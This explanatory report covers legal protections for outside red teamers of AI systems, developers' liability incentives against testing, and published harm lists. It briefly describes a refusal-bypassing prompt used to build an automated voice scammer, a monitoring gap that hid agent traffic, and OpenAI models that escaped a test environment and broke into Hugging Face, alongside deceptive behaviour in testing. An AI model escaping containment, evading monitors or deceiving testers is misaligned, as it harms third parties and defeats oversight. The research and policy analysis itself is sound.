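# Safe harbours and specified harm lists for outside testing of AI systems

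## What do outside testing, safe harbours and harm lists mean?

Outside testing of an AI system is done by people its developer does not employ. Much of it is red teaming, in which a tester deliberately tries to make the system behave harmfully so that someone can fix the flaw. This puts testers at legal risk, because a realistic test often looks the same as misuse. A safe harbour is a rule or promise that someone whose conduct meets stated conditions will not face a stated penalty, such as a lawsuit or the loss of an account. A harm list is a written list of the categories of harm testers should look for, with the definition and boundaries of each.

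### Red teaming and benchmarks

The term "red team" comes from security, where it means a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, note that AI researchers use it for a broader set of flaws, and for testers who may not have the developer's consent. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined the practice as a "structured testing effort" to find an AI system's flaws and weak points, including discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as security breaches (quoted in Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*).

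A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a fixed scoring method, so anyone can run several models on the same items and compare the results. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that benchmarks measure only harms that somebody has already defined. Their team at Microsoft wanted to know whether a language model could run a scam by itself. They wrote a prompt that got round the model's refusals, briefed it on persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. Red teamers at OpenAI were also surprised to find that GPT-4o's voice mode sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice.

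A harm that a red team discovers can become the subject of a later benchmark. The distinction between red teaming and benchmarking has become less clear as testers automate their attacks, a problem that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses.

Red teamers can work with or without a harm list. Ahmad and colleagues describe exploratory campaigns, in which OpenAI gave testers open-ended instructions, and structured ones, in which it named the domains and likely attackers beforehand. Their sample areas include the natural sciences, cybersecurity, bias, and violence and self-harm, each with a few starting questions. A usage policy can look much like a harm list, but it sets out what the developer forbids customers to do with the system. Because the two overlap, a tester who works conscientiously through a harm list will often break the usage policy at every step.

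### Four kinds of outside tester

An evaluator under contract usually has the broadest permission. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the developer and evaluator agree before work starts on what the evaluator may see, how it will handle confidential material and stay independent, and what legal protection applies. Evaluators can get extensive access. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found, among other things, that changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic and removed it from monitoring entirely. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face,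 another AI company.

Most commissioned tests are smaller. OpenAI also keeps a network of vetted red teamers, some of whom work for it as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

In a bug bounty, the developer publishes rules and pays participants for flaws that fit them. Participants have permission to test only within those rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered one model in one product and was open only to applicants the company accepted. It offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five questions in a biosafety set. OpenAI then turned this into a standing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. It set 27 July 2026 as the last day for testing GPT-5.5, after which the same test would fall outside the rules. Other bounties are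 open to everyone, such as the one OpenAI launched in March 2026 for safety and abuse problems, including those that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities.

Government institutes test models on behalf of the state. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK institutes among its outside testers, along with private laboratories such as METR and Apollo Research. The institutes' staff are public officials, but in these cases they got access much as private evaluators do, because the company agreed to provide a model.

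Uninvited researchers have only an ordinary customer account, and its terms generally forbid this kind of testing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (get round its refusals) to assess a threat to national security, which the companies' policies did not allow. Researchers can avoid needing an account by downloading a model whose developer has released its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and testing it on their own machines, but they then learn about that model rather than the closed ones that most people use.

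Uninvited researchers matter because the developer did not choose them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists freedom from commercial and contractual ties to the developer as a distinctive strength of third-party evaluation. A contracted evaluator can protect some of that independence through the terms of the contract, but the developer still decides whether to sign it.

Suppose three people send the same model the same request for instructions on making a dangerous virus spread more easily, worded to get round the model's refusals. One is a contracted evaluator whose agreement covers biological risks. Another is a bounty hunter whom the developer has accepted onto a programme that covers this model until the end of the month. The third is an academic with an ordinary subscription and no invitation. The model gives all three the same answer. The evaluator has done the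 contracted work, the bounty hunter has earned a reward, or broken the rules if the programme has ended, and the academic has violated the usage policy.

### Civil and criminal liability

Civil liability is owed to another party, usually a private one, such as a developer that sues a tester for money or for an order to stop. Because the claim belongs to the developer, the developer can waive it or promise in advance never to bring it. Criminal liability is owed to the state. A prosecutor brings the case, the penalty can be prison, and the developer cannot waive the charges. A developer can also suspend a tester's account without going to court, so a promise not to suspend testers (a technical safe harbour) is separate from a promise not to sue them (a legal safe harbour).

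The two American statutes that worry testers most can both lead to civil suits or criminal prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing the technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues note that violating Section 1201 can be criminal if the violation is wilful and for commercial gain.

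Longpre and colleagues conclude that a company's safe harbour protects against civil but not criminal liability. This is generally right, but several CFAA offences require access "without authorization", so a developer that clearly authorises a test removes something the prosecutor would have to prove. Bans on content do not depend on authorisation in this way. Knowingly prompting a model for certain material, especially images and video, can be illegal in some jurisdictions whatever the purpose. If the three testers had asked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the evaluator's contract would not by itself have made the request lawful.

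### Forms of legal protection

Six kinds of protection come up in debates about AI testing, and people often call several of them "safe harbours".

| Protection | What it does | Who grants it | Whom it binds | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to sue | Gives up the developer's own civil claims | The developer | That developer only | The developer, for future tests; for past tests it depends on the wording |
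| Indemnity | Covers the tester's losses if somebody else sues | The developer or another backer, by contract | Whoever signed it | The signatory, only as the contract allows |
| Non-prosecution policy | Guides prosecutors not to bring certain charges | The prosecuting authority | Its own prosecutors, as internal guidance | The authority, at any time |
| Affirmative defence | Defeats a claim if the defendant proves it | The legislature or the courts | Courts and whoever brings the claim | The legislature, or the courts for defences they created |
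| Testing defence | Makes authorised testing no offence | The legislature, usually with an official who approves testers | Prosecutors and courts | The legislature by repeal, or the official by ending an approval |
| Evidence privilege | Keeps certain material out of legal proceedings | The legislature or the courts | Courts and opposing parties | The lawmaker; the holder can also waive it |

Writers on AI testing sometimes say "indemnify" when they mean a promise not to sue. The difference matters when someone other than the developer sues. A test of an AI agent may touch another company's service, and OpenAI's public safety bounty requires people testing certain connections to outside tools to obey the terms of any third party involved. OpenAI cannot waive that third party's claims, but an indemnity would at least cover the cost of them. The model commitment that Longpre and colleagues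 drafted for developers is more limited. If somebody else sues, the company will "take steps to make known" that the research was in good faith, which might help the tester in court but would not cover legal costs.

The strength of a promise not to sue depends on how it is worded. HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes for others, publishes standard wording for security research and AI research. It argues that the organisation making the promise should not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, and should not be able to withdraw protection retroactively.

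An affirmative defence has more legal force than a promise or a prosecutor's policy, since a court must apply it. But defendants can use it only once somebody has brought a case, and they may have to pay a lawyer for two years even if they win. A testing defence gives earlier certainty because the approval comes before the test. The main example is the United Kingdom's, which concerns CSAM.

Evidence privilege addresses developers' concerns more than testers'. Charnock and colleagues warn that sharing board minutes, incident reports and unredacted safety reports with an evaluator may expose them to compelled disclosure, and that developers may withhold them for this reason. They propose that the evaluator notify the developer of any legal demand, where the law permits, and seek confidential treatment for the material. This is much weaker than a privilege, because an agreement between two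 organisations cannot prevent a court from ordering disclosure.

### How software security arrived at its protections

Most of these ideas come from software security, where outsiders have long looked for flaws in products uninvited. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, told Alger (2024) that companies had often used the DMCA to "clap-back at security researchers", which discouraged people from starting research. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made the same complaint about the CFAA in a response that Dissent (2022) reposted in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start*.

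Krebs on Security (2022), a news site whose author regularly hears from researchers wanting advice, reports that most of them fear trouble from the company with the flaw, not from the government. Often they also suspect that they went too far. In a typical case, someone discovers that they can retrieve any customer's record from a website and downloads them all instead of taking a few as proof.

Vulnerability disclosure policies were a response to both problems. These policies state which of a company's systems outsiders may test, how they must report what they find, and how long they must keep it private, commonly 90 days. In return, the company usually promises not to sue. The Justice Department published a framework for vulnerability disclosure programmes in 2017. In 2024 a senior official, Nicole Argentieri, said that her division was updating the framework to cover AI systems, according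 to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*.

Criminal law changed next, when the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. It held that a person does not violate the act by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. On 19 May 2022 the Department of Justice replaced its 2014 charging policy and, for the first time, directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The new policy, section *9-48.000* of the department's manual for federal prosecutors, takes its definition of such research from a 2021 copyright rulemaking. The researcher must access a computer solely for "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability". The work must be done "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", and the results must be used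 primarily to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer. Looking for security flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify.

Another part of the policy may be more useful to somebody testing an AI model. Federal prosecutors will not treat a breach of a public website's terms of service as a CFAA crime in itself, whatever the user's motives. This gives the academic with the ordinary subscription some reassurance. But once the academic has received and understood an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter from the developer, the Department regards any further access as unauthorised, and the academic can rely only on the good-faith provision.

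The policy guides only federal prosecutors and states that it creates no right enforceable in court. Orin Kerr, a law professor at Berkeley, told Krebs on Security that a defendant therefore cannot have a charge dismissed on the ground that the work was good-faith research. The policy also has no effect on civil claims under the CFAA, according to a commentary on Mondaq. Kerr could not think of a CFAA case in which the policy would have made a substantive difference. This suggests that it mostly put existing practice in writing, though the evidence is limited because cases that prosecutors quietly decline leave little trace.

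The words "security flaw or vulnerability" are also hard to apply to AI. They easily cover a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal another user's data, but may not cover one that makes it produce racist abuse or bad medical advice, because that involves no security failure. HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) asked the Department to protect good-faith AI red teaming as well. In early 2026, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the 2022 language still "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Longpre and colleagues proposed to AI developers in 2024 that protection extend to tests for any behaviour that a usage policy forbids.

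## Why might a developer avoid looking for harms in its own system?

Developers worry that test results may later help someone sue them. A developer that has found its chatbot encouraging self-harm may do worse in court than one that never tested for it. Vanian (2026), in *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, writes that the work of a company's own researchers "can become a liability". If so, companies may become less willing to study harm to their users openly. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes this risk as especially important for AI tools, whose long-term effects on people are still unclear.

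### The argument

1. A test creates a record. Testers save their prompts and the model's answers, and engineers discuss them in messages and reports.
2. The record can prove what the developer knew, and when. In American civil cases each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery.
3. Knowledge raises liability. A company that knows of a danger may have a duty to warn users about it. If it knew and did nothing, a jury may add punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim. Regulators can also demand the records and bring cases of their own.
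4. Nobody can say how much testing is enough. Official guidance generally recommends testing without naming an amount that would satisfy a court, so a developer cannot earn protection by completing a set programme.
5. A cautious developer therefore skips some tests, or runs them without writing down the results.

Testing can add to a developer's liability, but it can also reduce it by letting the developer fix a flaw before it hurts anyone. A developer that thinks only about its legal costs will avoid a test if the test adds more liability than it removes.

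### A simple model

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A developer that cares only about money is deciding whether to test for one kind of flaw. Let:

- q be the chance that the test finds a flaw
- L be the liability if the flaw stays unnoticed
- M be the liability that remains after a fix
- c be the cost of the test
- K be the added exposure from having known about the flaw

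Without the test, the developer expects to pay qL. With the test, it pays c for certain and has a chance q of also paying M + K. Any flaw that the test would miss costs the same either way, so it drops out. Testing pays when

q(L − M) > c + qK

Suppose that q = 0.2, L = $50 million, M = $5 million and c = $1 million. The left side, the expected saving from finding and fixing the flaw, is 0.2 × $45 million = $9 million. If K is $10 million, the right side is $1 million + $2 million = $3 million, and the developer should test. If K is $45 million, the right side is $1 million + $9 million = $10 million, and the developer should not test. The two sides are equal when K is $40 million.

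Dividing both sides by q and rearranging gives K < L − M − c/q. If K is larger than L − M, no test pays, even a free one. A more effective test is then worse for the developer, because it is more likely to find the flaw. The break-even value of K is also lower when a flaw is hard to fix. If the best available fix only reduces liability from $50 million to $40 million, the break-even value falls from $40 million to $5 million.

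The model's main weakness is that it treats K as a fixed number, when K depends on what the developer does with the result. A developer that fixes a flaw within a week has to explain only a week's delay, while one that leaves the flaw in place for two years may face a jury that wants to punish it. A K of $45 million is therefore hard to believe for a flaw that the developer fixes quickly and completely, but much easier to believe for one that it fixes late or only partly.

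### Internal research as evidence in court

The best evidence on this question comes from lawsuits against social media companies, particularly Meta, which hired social scientists to study how its services affected users. On 25 March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had used their platforms compulsively since childhood. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jurors decided both companies knew their platforms were dangerous to minors, or likely to be, and did not warn users adequately. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, then recommended another $3 million in punitive damages after deciding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

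Internal documents were central to the case of a woman who won a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google. Her lawyer pointed jurors to documents about what top officials at both companies knew in his closing argument, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The trial was a test case for about 2,000 others. Plaintiffs can reuse the same documents, so one piece of research may expose a company to far more liability than a single verdict. Meta appealed in July, as Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports.

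A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the state used internal messages and documents to argue that Meta had repeatedly ignored warnings. Lee (2026) reports that jurors also watched recorded testimony in which lawyers asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, what the company had learned from its internal research. The jury applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations. When a law counts violations this way, the penalty for a known problem can grow with the number of people it reaches.

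In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) traces the federal lawsuit to an investigation that followed newspaper reports in 2021 revealing that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health. The states also accused Meta of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, so it is impossible to say how much of the $17 billion is due to what Meta knew about that harm.

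These cases are good evidence that internal records can prove knowledge, and that such proof can be expensive. They are weaker evidence that research is dangerous to a company that acts on it. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta knew about the harm, kept the features that caused it and reassured the public. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, told Vanian that the findings seemed to contradict how the company portrayed itself. Some of the documents jurors saw were not about safety. One, a memo about winning teenage users that included the line "we must bring them in as tweens", would have been a problem for Meta even if it had never hired a safety researcher.

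AI developers may be more exposed than social media companies. A 1996 US law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and the Los Angeles jurors were told to ignore the content the woman had seen. A chatbot's answers, however, come from the developer's own system, so AI developers probably cannot defend themselves as neutral hosts, Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* argues. Congress could increase their exposure further. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. But greater liability does not always discourage testing, because it raises L as well as K, and a developer that expects to pay heavily for undiscovered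 flaws has more reason to look for them.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Regulators can ask for test records without waiting for a lawsuit. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it had begun that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency wanted marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Because the FTC can act against deceptive practices, it could compare what a company told customers in its marketing with what the company's own staff had found.

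On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives as well. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI in June over the safety of its users. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

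The FTC's investigation fits the argument for avoiding tests. It followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively during testing, so the companies were answering questions about events their own tests had triggered. A developer that ran fewer tests would have had fewer such incidents to explain.

However, some of these incidents reached other companies' systems, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A regulator would probably have taken an interest in those incidents regardless of how the developer kept its records. The FTC has also not yet shown that either company did anything wrong.

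A developer with no records would not necessarily be better off. In September 2025 the FTC asked seven companies how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) reports that the agency asked what the companies had done to evaluate safety. A company that had avoided testing would have had little to report. Keeping quiet about incidents has also become riskier. In October 2026 a federal task force that the FTC's chair helps to lead announced that AI companies must immediately report incidents and fix them.

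### Research that lawyers tried to limit

The cases so far concern what happens after a company has done the research. Direct evidence that legal fears stop research is rarer, partly because a test that nobody ran leaves no record. The clearest example is in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, an October 2025 D.C. Superior Court ruling about four internal Meta documents. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing a large group of lawsuits over teenagers' mental health.

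In two of the documents, Meta researchers passed on advice from the company's lawyers to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable and that government investigators might use. A third described the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk it posed in lawsuits. The fourth recounted legal advice about a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Judge Yvonne Williams noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work.

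Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. That reply does not address research that never took place. But the case shows only how one company behaved while plaintiffs were already suing it. A developer that is preparing to launch a new model and expects no lawsuit has less reason to interfere with research.

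Developers may also have more mundane reasons for not testing. In *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025), DLA Piper, a law firm that tests AI products for large companies, describes clients that leave testing until just before launch or even later. The firm mostly blames budgets and organisation. Generative AI is cheap to adopt but expensive to test, and the people who build a product often work separately from those who manage its risks. Some product teams delay involving lawyers, hoping the project will be too far along to stop by the time they do. DLA Piper sells early testing, so it has an interest in describing late testing as a common mistake. Even so, a missing test is not by itself evidence of legal caution.

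### Testing through lawyers

A developer that wants test results without the legal risk can try to run the test through its lawyers. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer out of court if they were made to get legal advice. The developer asks a law firm whether its product complies with the law, and the firm directs the testing and reports the results as part of its advice. If a plaintiff later demands the report, the developer claims privilege.

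Law firms already test AI systems. Lawyers at DLA Piper have tried to get unlawful or embarrassing answers from products including a shopping assistant and chatbots for patients and doctors. The firm promotes this testing as a way to find legal problems early, not to keep the results secret.

In the model, privilege lowers K and raises c, the cost of the test. If K is $45 million, the right side of the inequality is $10 million, which is more than the $9 million saving, so the developer does not test. If hiring lawyers halves K to $22.5 million but doubles c to $2 million, the right side falls to $6.5 million and the developer tests. This is the best argument for allowing privilege, since a secret test that leads to a fix is better for users than no test.

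The protection has large gaps, though, because privilege covers communications and not the facts behind them, a distinction the Supreme Court drew in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* in 1981. A plaintiff who cannot get the law firm's report can still ask an engineer under oath how the model behaved, or enter the same prompts to see how it responds.

The communication must also be about legal advice. Most testing helps a company decide whether to release a product and how to improve it, which is ordinary business. Copying a lawyer into an email about test results is unlikely to make the email privileged. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to broadly block a former Meta researcher from testifying about his communications with the company's in-house lawyers.

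A developer can also lose privilege by sharing the protected material. Judge Williams ruled that general public statements about research did not waive privilege, so a company can say that it tests its products without having to disclose its files. But it gives up the privilege if it reveals the substance of the advice to outsiders. If it shows a court part of a privileged report to gain an advantage, such as the reassuring results of a test, it may have to hand over the rest. The need for secrecy also makes privileged testing unsuitable for independent testers who want to publish.

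The crime-fraud exception removes privilege when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. Judge Williams applied it to the four Meta documents, reasoning that it also covers other serious misconduct that undermines the legal process. She found only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that Meta had acted on its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability, and did not decide whether it had done so. The U.S. Chamber (2026), a business lobby that had urged the appeal court to reverse her ruling, reports that the court refused to do so in July 2026. The appeal judges held that the ruling was not a "clear and indisputable error", which is weaker than holding that it was correct.

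In January, a federal judge in California had reached the opposite result about certain Meta documents on its research into young users, according to *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026). These disputes leave some uncertainty about how far lawyers can go in shaping research. Meta lost its privilege because its lawyers had advised it to remove or limit findings, so the disputes are less of a threat to a developer whose lawyers commission a test, report the results honestly and advise it to fix the flaws.

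### Reasons to test anyway

Ignorance of a flaw often does not protect a developer from liability for negligence, because a court can ask what a reasonably careful company would have discovered. A developer that releases a chatbot for teenagers without checking how it responds to talk of suicide may be liable because it did not check. In the model, this raises L. If failing to test adds $10 million to the liability for an unnoticed flaw, the left side becomes 0.2 × $55 million = $11 million, and testing pays even when K is $45 million.

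Governments increasingly expect a record too. DLA Piper points to 2024 guidance in which the US Justice Department tells prosecutors to consider whether a company has assessed the risks of the technology it uses, and whether it monitors and tests that technology. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, so they would break the law if they left a test undocumented. Some legislators have also tried to reward testing with a legal defence.

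Crowell & Moring drew a similar lesson from the verdicts against Meta, advising companies to audit their product designs and record the safety reasons for their choices. Keeping no records avoids creating incriminating evidence, but it also leaves a company unable to show that it was careful.

The leading AI developers publish long reports on their models' failures, although no law prevents those reports from being used against them in court. This is further evidence against the argument. OpenAI disclosed GPT-4o's voice imitation, and METR's findings about Anthropic's monitoring also became public. Such disclosures would be hard to explain if K were usually large enough to make testing not worth the risk.

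Fear of the consequences may still deter developers from looking for harms, even though some publish their test results. A published report covers only the tests the developer chose to run and was willing to describe, and readers cannot tell what it left out. The companies that publish most also have unusual reasons to do so, including pressure from governments and their own staff. A retailer that builds a shopping assistant on someone else's model has much less to gain from publishing the assistant's failures.

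### Which harms developers may avoid testing for

Developers are probably most hesitant to look for harms to ordinary users that are common, hard to fix and easy to sue over. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a likely example. The features that encourage it may also bring in revenue, so a complete fix would be costly, and the parents of affected teenagers can sue. The same is true of poor responses to users who are thinking about self-harm. These harms are also the closest to those in the Meta cases.

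Developers may also avoid testing for discrimination. To find out whether a hiring tool treats men and women differently, a developer has to calculate its results for each group, and a rejected applicant would want those figures in court. Developers may avoid testing for bad medical and financial advice as well. DLA Piper finds that some systems often produce potentially unlawful answers in normal use. A test for such answers is therefore likely to find some, which in the model makes testing less attractive once K is greater than L − M.

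The argument is less convincing for biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. Governments want these tests, and a developer gains credibility by running them. A company that wanted to avoid finding such harms would be unlikely to offer a biology bounty, as OpenAI has. Developers may also avoid testing for CSAM, but the legal ban on creating the material is a separate obstacle.

Outside testers weaken a developer's incentive to stay ignorant. Once a researcher emails a developer about a flaw, the developer knows about it. It cannot claim privilege over a message from a stranger, and the researcher can prove when the message was sent. By then the developer has incurred much of K, so its best option is usually to fix the flaw. A developer that still prefers not to know can decline to provide a way to report flaws, or forbid outside testing in its terms of service.

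## What does a harm list contain, and who publishes one?

Governments, developers and an industry association publish lists of harms. Most lists name topics, and few give enough detail for a tester to decide whether a particular answer from an AI system counts as a listed harm. A developer that doesn't want a harm found can leave it off the list it gives to testers, or describe it so vaguely that nobody can tell whether a test found it.

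### The parts of a usable entry

A tester given only the word "defamation" has to guess what separates it from rudeness. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines twelve hazards for AILuminate, a chatbot benchmark from the industry association MLCommons. The entry below takes its definition and boundary from that paper, but the mayor and the last three lines are illustrations.

- Name: Defamation.
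- Definition: A response that is verifiably false and likely to injure the reputation of a living person.
- Just inside: The chatbot states that a named, serving mayor went to prison for bribery, although no court ever convicted her.
- Just outside: The chatbot accurately reports a mayor's conviction, or invents a bribery scandal for a mayor in a novel.
- Severity threshold: A false accusation of crime or professional misconduct counts. A wrong date of birth does not.
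- Successful elicitation: The accusation appears in at least three of ten new conversations, and the tester has checked it against public records.
- Limits on the tester: Use only public figures, do not publish the false claims, and stop after ten conversations.

Examples of acceptable and unacceptable responses settle more disputes than the definition of a harm does. Ghosh and colleagues give each entry one rule for acceptable responses and one for unacceptable ones. A chatbot may describe or give information about most crimes, but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" them. Their defamation rule forbids damaging falsehoods about living people and permits them about anyone who has been dead for at least 25 years. Neither half of the rule covers a person who died ten years ago, so two careful testers could score the same answer differently.

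Under AILuminate, a response either violates the rules or does not, with no scale of severity, so one sentence encouraging a murder and a complete plan for it each count as one violation. Raters instead apply a test of common knowledge. A chatbot may give generic information that is too indirect to act on, unless the user has shown malicious intent, but it must not supply obscure information or assemble public facts into a plan of action.

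For self-harm, MLCommons has piloted a finer-grained method, described in its *Robust Assessment Standard*. Specialists in clinical psychiatry rated how suicidal the user seemed from the prompt, then used that rating to judge the response. Under this method, the same answer might be acceptable for a student writing an essay and dangerous for someone in crisis.

An entry also has to define success. OpenAI's biology bounty set a strict standard, requiring one prompt to get answers to all five questions. In AILuminate, several AI models together judge a single response to a single prompt, and people check a small share of the ratings. A response counts if it breaks the rule for any hazard, so a prompt about fraud succeeds if the answer is racist abuse. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that testing single exchanges misses harm that builds up over a long conversation.

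Harm lists usually omit limits on what the tester may do. Usage policies contain some, but mostly as bans on testing itself. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing the company's safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization". Neither policy includes guidance for uninvited testers on how to test safely.

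### The main published lists

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, publishes the main US government list in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a profile for generative AI also known as AI 600-1. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

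China has published two closely related lists. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) succeeded it as a national standard and took effect on 1 November 2025.

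| List | Legal force | Categories | Required number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, generative AI profile (AI 600-1) | Voluntary guidance | 12 risks | None in the list |
| Ghosh and colleagues, AILuminate v1.0 | None; an industry benchmark | 12 hazards | 12,000 prompts for an official grade, 1,000 per hazard |
| European Commission, Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties under the AI Act | 4 named systemic risks, plus others the developer identifies | None in the list |
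| TC260, TC260-003 | Technical document that supports a compulsory assessment | 31 risks | Recommended bank of 2,000 questions; at least 1,000 drawn for each of three checks |
| State Administration for Market Regulation, GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended national standard that supports official filing | 31 risks | Reference method: bank of 2,000 questions; at least 1,000 drawn for each of two checks |
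| Anthropic, usage policy | Terms that bind users | 15 headings of prohibited use | None; it is not a test plan |

The number of categories in a list is a poor guide to how much it covers, because the publishers count different things. Ghosh and colleagues count hazards (potential sources of harm) that can appear in a chatbot's response. NIST counts risks, some of which no prompt could reveal, such as the energy used to train a model or a supplier's badly vetted software. Anthropic counts kinds of user conduct.

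Publishers also group the same harms differently. NIST puts violence, hatred, self-harm and illegal activity into one category, while AILuminate spreads them over several. The Chinese lists have nine categories for discrimination, but AILuminate v1.0 has none for bias, though its developers were still considering adding one. Some categories reflect the publisher's politics. The first risk on both Chinese lists is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, which few testers elsewhere would treat as a harm.

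The European Code has the shortest list and the highest thresholds. Its four named risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. To count, a model generally has to contribute substantially to one of these risks, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers. Developers that sign the Code must also consider whether their model creates other systemic risks. The Commission's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to public mental health, and child sexual abuse material. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, so a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the act's requirements another way.

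### Question quotas in the Chinese standard

Both Chinese documents call for at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks, which cover discrimination and content that violates "socialist core values", and at least 20 on each of 14 others, including infringement of privacy and danger to health. These minimums add up to (17 × 50) + (14 × 20) = 1,130 questions. The provider can distribute the remaining 870 in the bank of 2,000 as it likes.

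Twenty questions are too few to detect a rare failure reliably. If a model fails a fraction p of all questions on some risk, its chance of passing n independent questions is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to the usual 5% threshold and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect score. That rate is about 14% for 20 questions, 6% for 50 and 0.3% for 1,000, the number of questions AILuminate uses for each hazard.

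The pass mark has a similar weakness. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks, but the calculation pools the risks. If 20 questions in a bank of 2,000 are about danger to health, they make up only 1% of the bank, so a model could fail all of them and still pass.

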